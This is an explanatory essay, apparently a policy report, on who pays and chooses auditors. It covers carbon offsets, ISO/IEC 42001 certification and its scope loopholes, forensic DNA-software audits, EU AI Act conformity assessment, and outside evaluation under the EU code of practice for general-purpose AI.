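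Carbon offsets are a closer parallel. Their auditors must judge whether a project cuts emissions that would otherwise have occurred. The legal scholars Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese, quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, say that "no quantitative measurement" can settle this. They examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Verra is the largest registry of voluntary credits, and according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), 64 per cent of its approved auditors still active in December 2024 had been involved in those projects.

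Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the researchers picked projects already under criticism, and that payment by the audited party is normal in regulated industries. That selection means the 64 per cent is not an error rate, but payment by the audited party was just as normal in Gujarat. Giles told Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that auditors may interpret evidence in the client's favour without consciously deciding to. That kind of bias would be hard to catch by re-measurement, so the choice of auditor may matter even more for judgements than for measurements of smoke.

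### Who else could pay for AI audits

Philanthropy and payments from the companies being assessed currently fund AI assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. New state laws do not settle who should choose and pay them. Illinois has each large frontier developer retain its own auditor, and California requires evaluators to show independence to earn a state designation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or merely invite them in. Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. Simulations suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by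 about 50 points.

Under the mildest reform, the developer still pays the auditor but has less influence over it. Brundage and colleagues propose that payment not depend on the findings and that no client provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. Other fields set that threshold at 10 or 15 per cent, which may be unworkable with so few frontier developers to audit. A flat fee also leaves the auditor with an incentive to please the developer in order to win next year's contract.

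A public body could appoint private auditors and pay them from a pool, which is the option closest to the Gujarat design. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects this to reduce conflicts of interest, though not to remove them if the auditor also sells the developer other services. It warns that delays could limit the supply of audits and that private auditors would have less authority than the state to demand evidence. Random assignment also works best with many qualified candidates, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety, and some of the best-qualified experts hold shares in the developers. Frequent rotation would also waste some of the auditors' knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues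 (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously.

A levy on the industry could fund such a pool without using taxpayers' money. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. But if an industry body administered the money, developers would still be choosing their auditors, only collectively. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money, allocating it, selecting evaluators and paying them as separate steps, so developers could fund the system without having a say in the other steps.

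Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits because they pay for covered losses. But that reason extends only to losses they cover, and some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. A catastrophe far beyond the policy limit would hardly affect the price of cover. Insurers also compete for developers' business, so one with a less demanding auditor might attract more customers.

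Business customers could pay instead, as investors pay some credit-rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But a customer that pays for an audit bears the whole cost while its competitors benefit from the findings. Kalkar and colleagues also note that businesses adopting AI rarely have the access to developers' information that an evaluation needs.

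Evaluators funded by philanthropy take no money from the developer, but they still need its permission to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage evaluators from publishing awkward findings. The same pressure would affect an auditor paid by the state, an insurer or a customer, unless the law gave it a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any of these models because there is so little evidence on how well they work, but in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. A trial in AI could start with tests that can be repeated, as smokestack measurements can, by assigning evaluators to them at random and having a second team rerun a fifth of the tests.

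## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and what they attest

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. A company can pay an outside certifier to audit it against the standard, and if it passes, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years. Like other management-system certificates, it covers how the company runs its AI work within a stated scope, not whether any model is safe.

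### What the standard requires

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) contains the full text. The standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. The company must decide which risks it will accept, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible consequences for individuals and society, and choose measures ("controls") to reduce those risks. It must also keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct the faults it finds. The same duties apply to a small clinic that uses AI and to a company that trains the largest models.

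An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, giving outsiders a way to report harm, and logging events at least while a system is in use. Many require the company to decide something and write it down. On testing, for example, the company must document its "verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for using them. The standard doesn't name a test or set a passing score, so a company could meet this control whether it tried its diagnostic tool on 50 patients or 50,000.

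The company writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave out a control that it judges unnecessary based on its own risk assessment, and it may add controls of its own design.

### From application to certificate

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifying management systems of every kind. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1 the auditors read the company's documents, review the proposed scope and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they visit, interview staff, watch processes and examine records to see whether the system works in practice. The certifier agrees the dates with the company in advance. Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and they must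 include a disclaimer about this in their report.

If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier need only accept the company's plan for correcting it. Someone other than the auditors decides whether to issue the certificate. The certifier then returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers matters such as complaints and changes but need not cover the whole system. In the third year, the certifier conducts a fuller audit to decide whether to renew the certificate.

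Between visits, the company must promptly tell the certifier about anything that may affect whether it still meets the standard. The rule's examples are changes to ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes, and don't include a new version of a model.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, was the first international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses to assess certifiers, reproduces many of ISO/IEC 42006's clauses.

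Several requirements protect the auditor's independence. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work.

Each auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. Lead auditors must normally have taken part in at least three 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 count instead. Some lead auditors today may therefore have much more experience checking security procedures than checking AI.

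A certifier must ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier concludes it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access. This is stronger than letting the company decide what the auditor sees. But the certifier decides what counts as adequate, and it may lose a client by being strict.

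ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't change who pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes scoring audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three scores is the audit's grade. An auditor paid by the company it audits, as most third-party auditors of algorithms are, ranks below one that somebody else appoints and pays. ISO/IEC 42006 deals mainly with the first scale. Logs that the system's provider controls score only 1 for evidence, so an audit that relies on them can't get a grade above 1, however independent the auditor is.

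### How a true certificate can mislead

The company sets the scope of its management system, so it can certify a single division or product. The word "organization" in the standard then refers only to the part inside the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks "relevant to the AI system". This should stop a company from excluding an awkward process from a certified product, but I don't expect it to stop the company from leaving out a whole product.

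Calder, the invented maker of software that sorts patients' messages by urgency, could use this freedom. Suppose it also sells Calder Reminders, which texts patients about their appointments. Calder wants a certificate before a hospital's tender closes, and its triage product would take longer to audit than Reminders.

1. Calder sets the scope as "the development and operation of Calder Reminders".
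2. The worst outcome in its risk assessment is a missed appointment. Managers accept the risk that remains.
3. Calder leaves out the control on letting outsiders report harm, on the ground that patients can ring the clinic, and records this in its statement of applicability.
4. Both products run on the same servers. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the risk assessment to cover such links, so Calder notes that a fault in the triage product could delay reminders. It doesn't have to assess what that product could do to a patient.
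5. The auditors read the documents, interview staff and find that two employees have no training records. Calder promises to fix this, and the certifier issues a certificate for Calder Reminders.

Calder now states on its home page that "Calder is ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The hospital asks each bidder for its triage software contract whether it holds a 42001 certificate, and Calder ticks yes. Both statements are true, but no outsider has examined Calder's triage software, which could put a patient with chest pain at the bottom of a queue.

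The certifier's rules partly prevent this. The certificate must state its scope unambiguously, give the version of the statement of applicability, and make clear that it doesn't authorise the company to label products. Clients may not imply that it covers activities outside that scope, and the certifier reviews how they refer to it at each surveillance audit. If a client misuses the certificate, the certifier can demand a correction, or suspend or withdraw it. But a short, literally accurate sentence on a home page is hard to police, and the certifier may never see the hospital's form.

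A buyer can find out more by asking the certifier, which must confirm a client's status and scope to anyone who asks. Sample wording in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from an audit firm, names one software platform and a dated statement of applicability. That statement is harder to get, because the company need only make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", though SAP, the business software company, publishes its own. The audit report is confidential unless the client agrees to release it.

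ISO/IEC 42001 does not reserve certificates for accredited certifiers, so a firm that no accreditation body has examined can issue one. The firm may follow every rule in 17021-1 and 42006, but no accreditor has checked. An accredited certificate usually carries the accreditation body's symbol, and a buyer who sees none should ask why. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body, describes this as a new certification market, in which buyers have had little time to learn which certifiers are careful.

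Including Calder's triage product in the scope would not have made the certificate a test of the product's safety. Suppose Calder had decided that it could accept the product misplacing 4 per cent of urgent messages. The auditors would check that Calder had a process for reaching this decision, tested the product as its own procedures require and recorded the result. They might question the figure, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate that would let them fail it. One stated purpose of the stage 2 audit is to confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

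The audit also doesn't check whether the company obeys the law. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) note in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a 42001 certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act, under which only harmonised European standards give a presumption of conformity.

### When an audit meets the standard but misses its purpose

Vague wording in an audit standard can cause similar trouble even when the standard calls for testing. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found this in forensic science, where American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA samples that are hard to interpret, such as mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, a suspect's profile and choices such as the estimated number of contributors. The software produces a likelihood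 ratio, which expresses how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, for instance that the suspect, rather than an unknown person, contributed to the mixture. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

A laboratory has to test such software on its own premises before using it in casework. One aim is to establish the range of samples, for example in number of contributors and amount of DNA, that give results good enough to use. The researchers treat these internal validation studies as audits. ASB 018, a standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board, set requirements for them in 2020.

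Courts use the results to decide whether to admit evidence. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

Jin and colleagues examined five public audit reports from laboratories of different sizes, covering different years and software versions. They first checked each report against the formal requirements of ASB 018 and concluded that all five could be read as compliant. They then used the standard and its factsheet to identify what its writers wanted an audit to achieve at each of five stages (setting the scope, identifying the standards to apply, analysing performance, making a judgement and communicating the results), and compared each report with those aims. Finally, they returned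 to the standard's wording to find out how an audit could miss the aims and still comply.

The reports fell short at all five stages. ASB 018 provides for testing the whole system, including its users, and for laboratories to restrict their use of the software in light of the failures they observe. The audits, however, mainly measured the software's performance, avoided describing errors as failures, and set no limits on the software's use. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

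The researchers trace these gaps to undefined terms, to requirements that laboratories can meet one by one without connecting them, and to requirements to "address" or "consider" something, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing. They recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work required, and the steps between a test and a decision. They also recommend that people other than a standard's intended users help write it, because the intended users tend to want flexibility.

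Five reports are a small sample, and whether a report complies with vague wording is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers studied what the laboratories wrote, which may leave out some of what they did. The laboratories were auditing their own use of the software, and an outside auditor might have pressed them harder but would have had to work from the same wording.

ISO/IEC 42001 has some of the same features. A company must "consider" the annex's controls that are relevant to its plans for handling risk, as well as the results of its impact assessment. A more demanding clause might require Calder to test its triage product in every language in which the product is sold, and to state the error rate at which it would withdraw the product. An auditor could then say plainly whether Calder had done so. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the genotyping study on 42001 audits because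 certifiers keep the reports confidential.

### The case for certifying the process

Defenders of the standard can reply that a company has to manage AI well before anyone can trust its tests. Someone has to be responsible for a system, keep the results of its risk assessments and act on complaints, and a test of one version of a model can't show whether anyone does. ISO (2025) argues that ISO/IEC 42006 makes these audits consistent and credible, which gives customers more confidence in the certificates. ISO has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells both standards, but the rules on advice and internal audits remove real conflicts of interest.

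Process certification is also feasible now, because auditors can check whether a company recorded who approved a release even without an agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous.

There is less evidence that working towards a certificate improves AI systems. Autischer and colleagues put a facial emotion recognition system from an art installation through a complete cycle of self-certification, using detailed criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, rather than ISO/IEC 42001. They rebuilt the original model but lacked the data to check its fairness across races and ages. After they changed the data and improved the model, it was more accurate and reliable and scored better on fairness when they assessed it again. They conclude that the criteria were most useful as a guide during development.

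The researchers assessed their own work, on one system, and covered only two of the catalogue's six areas. Their results support technical criteria more directly than they support management standards, because the catalogue examines an AI application itself and their technical tests exposed problems that a document review could have missed. Comparing faults at similar companies before and after certification would provide better evidence for ISO/IEC 42001.

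A separate scheme for certifying AI products can use a company's 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006. Calder's hospital could accept the certificate as evidence of how Calder runs its business and still require an outside test of the triage product before any patient's message goes through it.

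## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the European market. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the assessment is compulsory and covers the system itself. But for most of the uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems.

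Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI is also high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for products to 2 August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act as amended. No provider has yet had to complete the conformity assessment, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

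### From CV-scoring software to a CE mark

Marden, an invented company, plans to sell software that scores CVs and ranks applicants for recruiters, starting in early 2028. Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", so the software is high-risk. The intended purpose includes whatever Marden promises in its sales material, so the company can't avoid the rules by calling the product an office assistant in the manual while advertising it to recruiters as a way to find the best candidates.

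Marden must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most of these requirements state general aims. For example, Marden must check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, test the software against thresholds it has set in advance, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe a calculation like New York's impact ratio, and Marden judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

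Marden then writes the technical documentation, which covers design choices, the origin of the data, accuracy for specific groups of people, and "potentially discriminatory impacts". The file must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. This is far more than a New York employer has to produce, but Marden only has to show the file to the authorities when they ask. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

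Marden also needs a quality management system, with written procedures on 13 matters that include testing, data, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers. This requirement resembles ISO/IEC 42001, except that the system must ensure compliance with the Act, so Marden can't leave its CV software out of the scope.

The conformity assessment comes next. Under Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control, Marden checks three things:

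1. Its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the software does too.
3. The way Marden developed the software and monitors it matches the documentation.

Nobody outside Marden takes part, and Annex VI doesn't require the people who check the software to be different from those who built it.

If Marden is satisfied, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. The signatory gives their name and function, and the declaration states that Marden issues it under its sole responsibility. The required wording has no equivalent of "to the best of my knowledge", which the US software attestation allowed, but the Act doesn't specify how senior the signatory must be. Marden has to keep the declaration up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

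Marden then adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. If an outside assessor took part, its identification number follows the mark. If an AI system's CE mark has no number, the provider therefore assessed the system itself, though few buyers are likely to know this.

Finally, Article 49 requires Marden to register the software in a public EU database. The entry describes the software's purpose and logic and includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the software is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. Rejected applicants could look all this up in one place, whereas in New York researchers had to search hundreds of employers' websites.

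After the launch, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that Marden planned for in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which gives providers a reason to describe their future updates broadly. Employers that use the software must tell applicants about it, follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. National authorities can demand the documentation and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. These fines are much larger than New York's, but they also depend on an authority deciding to investigate.

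### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system covered by Annex III poses no significant risk if the system meets any of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that only converts CVs to a standard layout would probably qualify.

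Marden's software would not qualify for the exemption, which never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, and scoring a CV almost certainly fits that definition. The EU rule therefore avoids the largest loophole in New York's law, which lets an employer escape the audit by giving the score less weight. In the EU, the software is high-risk however little recruiters rely on it.

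A harder case would be a rival's software that extracts each applicant's qualifications and years of experience into a table for recruiters to sort. The rival could call this preparatory work, while an applicant whose career break put her at the bottom of the table could call it profiling. The rival decides first which it is, and nobody has to approve that decision.

However, the rival must document its reasoning before selling the software, give it to the authorities on request and register the software in the EU database. The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept it but shortened the entry. The rival still has to identify itself and its software, describe the software's purpose and status, and name the condition it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the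 countries where it sells the software. The preamble justifies the shorter entry as more proportionate, but the rival already has to write down its reasoning, so publishing a short summary would have taken very little extra work.

Even the shorter entry helps outsiders. In New York, researchers who found no audit couldn't tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law. In the EU, they will be able to ask about any CV tools on sale that are missing from the database. A tool may still be missing for a legitimate reason, because a provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III doesn't have to register or document anything.

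### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For some systems it is a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to do third-party assessments. The choice of assessor can depend on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system built to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

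| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including employment | The provider |
| Medical devices and other products under EU product law | Whoever the product law requires, applying the AI Act's requirements as well |

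Biometrics here means identifying people remotely, categorising them by their physical features, and recognising emotions. Providers of these systems may forgo outside assessment if they apply the standards. A vague standard would therefore both weaken the requirements and let providers avoid outside scrutiny.

Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII is much more demanding than internal control. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and where necessary gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model, but only after exhausting other reasonable means of checking conformity. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which it carries out periodic audits and assesses any change that could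 affect compliance. If Marden needed this assessment, someone outside the company would examine its bias tests before any employer used the software.

Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not sell consultancy that would compromise that independence. They must report refused certificates to the national authority and to each other, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another. But a provider can normally choose any notified body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat had when the factories chose them.

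The Act removes that choice in some cases. When a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has also been responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of the largest online platforms. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and receive their fees directly from the provider. This is somewhat closer to the Gujarat design, but the amendment doesn't require random assignment, fixed fees or repeat tests.

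The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without new legislation. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence of how well internal control works unless national authorities check a sample of self-assessed systems, including those that nobody has complained about.

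### A self-assessment in practice

Autischer and colleagues assessed an art installation's emotion-recognition system against Fraunhofer's catalogue, and their experiment gives some idea of what self-assessment involves. Under the Act, the system would probably need assessment by a notified body today, because it is biometric and most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet.

The rebuilt version of the original model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54 per cent accuracy. That looked tolerable, since random guessing among four equally common emotions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Technical tests then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent. Its entropy, a measure of indecision, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The model rated the four emotions almost equally likely, which nobody could have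 learned from the accuracy figure.

The researchers built a larger network, added images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. The new model reached 68 per cent accuracy, above their minimum of 60, and its confidence rose to 79 per cent. The old and new models were tested on different sets of images, so the improvement in accuracy is only approximate. The new model also seems somewhat overconfident, since its confidence is 11 points above its accuracy, though the researchers counted the increase in confidence as a gain in reliability.

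Their judgements about fairness are more relevant to the Act. The new model was right about nearly 70 per cent of white faces and 62 per cent of Black faces, and the researchers considered this gap acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46 per cent. They couldn't find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, so they recorded the low accuracy as a known limitation. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria, but added that the problem would need fixing before certification for other uses.

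That may be reasonable for an art installation. But Marden could use the same reasoning to accept lower accuracy for applicants over 55, on the grounds that its customers mostly hire graduates. Under internal control, it could document this reasoning, judge the risk acceptable and sign the declaration, and no outsider would have a chance to object before the software went on sale. If a notified body were involved, Marden would at least have to persuade it first.

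The experiment covered only a small part of what the Act requires. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and the researchers didn't set up a quality management system or draw up a declaration of conformity.

### Logs and how long they last

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. A provider of CV-screening software therefore has to work out whether the general duties require it to log each applicant's score, the version of the model that produced it, and whether the recruiter overrode the score.

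Article 18 requires Marden to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration for ten years after the software goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require Marden and the employers that use its software to keep the logs they each control for a period that suits the software's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that minimum.

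Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in January. In September, she learns from a former employee that the software gave her a low score because of a career break, and she complains. The authority can still read how Marden designed and tested the software. But if Marden and the employer both chose to keep logs for only six months, they may have lawfully deleted the log of how the software processed her CV. Logs may, however, contain personal data that the companies shouldn't keep indefinitely. One compromise would be to keep the score, the model version and a coded identifier for several years, and delete the CV sooner.

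The ten-year list also leaves out the trained model and the test data. Marden must keep its test logs and reports, but an investigator may not be able to rerun the tests.

These articles don't require protection against alteration either. The Act's security rules concern attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but the person with the strongest motive to change a log may work for the company under investigation. Marden could edit a record before handing it over, and the authority might have no way of noticing. A tamper-evident log would reveal the change, but the Act doesn't require one.

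### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect three days later. It set the new dates, shortened the registration entry and made it easier for notified bodies to qualify. An organisation that wants to assess AI under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can now make a single application if the product law allows it. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess the AI in those products if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

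The amendment also introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The codes distinguish, for example, emotion recognition from remote identification, and text processing from image processing. This should prevent a notified body that knows only medical imaging from certifying a chatbot. The code for emerging technologies, including AI agents, is so broad that it reveals much less about an assessor's competence.

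A high-risk system put on the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. If Marden sells its first copy in November 2027 instead of early 2028, it won't need an assessment, a declaration or an entry in the database until it makes a significant change. Software companies update their products often, so the length of the exemption will depend on what the authorities consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but software used by private employers has no such deadline.

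### Whether the delay was justified

The European Parliament and Council said the postponement was mainly because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready on time. They argued that without these, compliance would cost much more than expected, though the preamble gives no figure.

The standards were late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them in May 2023. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, the month in which the rules were due to apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the work. If the consultation on a draft goes well, they skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A standard may therefore gain legal effect with faults that its reviewers have already pointed out.

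EN 18286, on quality management, was the first major standard to arrive. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, about ten weeks after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. A draft on cybersecurity went out for consultation in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 35 AI standards still under development, though not all of them are needed for the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission also reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it, which adds further delay.

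Assessors were also in short supply. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate notified bodies and supervise the market. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the bodies that designate assessors of AI medical devices. The shortage is a strong argument for delay where the Act requires a notified body, because a company that can't find one can't lawfully sell its product.

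The argument is much weaker for Marden, which doesn't need a notified body. Harmonised standards are also voluntary. A provider that doesn't use them can instead describe in its documentation how it met the requirements. Marden could have started in August 2026 to document its tests, keep logs, name a signatory and register its software without any standard. The EU could have kept these duties on schedule and postponed only the requirements that are hard to interpret without a standard, such as "appropriate" accuracy.

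Providers could reply that a signed declaration covers all the requirements at once. A company that guessed wrong about what "appropriate" means would risk a fine, or have to repeat the work when the standard appeared. Small companies would find this hardest because they can't afford much legal advice. Authorities could have reduced the risk by promising not to fine companies that made a documented, good-faith attempt to comply, but such a promise is hard to get from 27 countries, some of which had not yet chosen an authority.

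The delay also disadvantages the people these systems assess, because for 16 more months the Act won't require employers to tell job applicants that software is scoring them. The exemption for existing systems makes this worse, because software that goes on sale during those months may stay exempt long after December 2027. The EU could have limited this harm by setting a final deadline for private employers' systems, as it did for those of public authorities.

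## Outside evaluation in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The code of practice is a voluntary document describing one way to comply with these rules. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft it and published the final text in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety and security chapter.

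The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, but its preamble lets them choose internal or external testing. The safety chapter goes further and requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators before release, with two exceptions.

### What signing does

Until a harmonised standard exists, a company may rely on the code under Article 55 of the Act to show that it meets its duties. Relying on the code is weaker than the presumption of conformity that such a standard would give. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could carry out every measure and still breach the Act.

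Signing still has practical value. It gives the company and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, a shared list of things to check. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can be as large as the fines for high-risk systems. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat signing the code as compliance there too.

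Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to the project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the rule on outside evaluators but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

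Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. If it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It could rely on internal tests alone, and the Commission would have to decide whether they were good enough.

### When outsiders must test a model

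Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk that the company identifies, in addition to the company's own tests. An evaluator who knows only biology can't cover every risk, because the list always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

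The company must do a full assessment before release, and again if it has reason to think that its grounds for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold. It must also update the assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when their abilities haven't changed. It can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so a new assessment doesn't always require a new outside test.

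Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. To count as independent, they must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

The company still chooses the evaluators, and the definition leaves unclear whether being paid by the company counts as financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer would surely not meet the definition, while one that earns 5 per cent probably would, although it may still want to be hired again, as auditors in Gujarat did. The code sets no threshold between the two.

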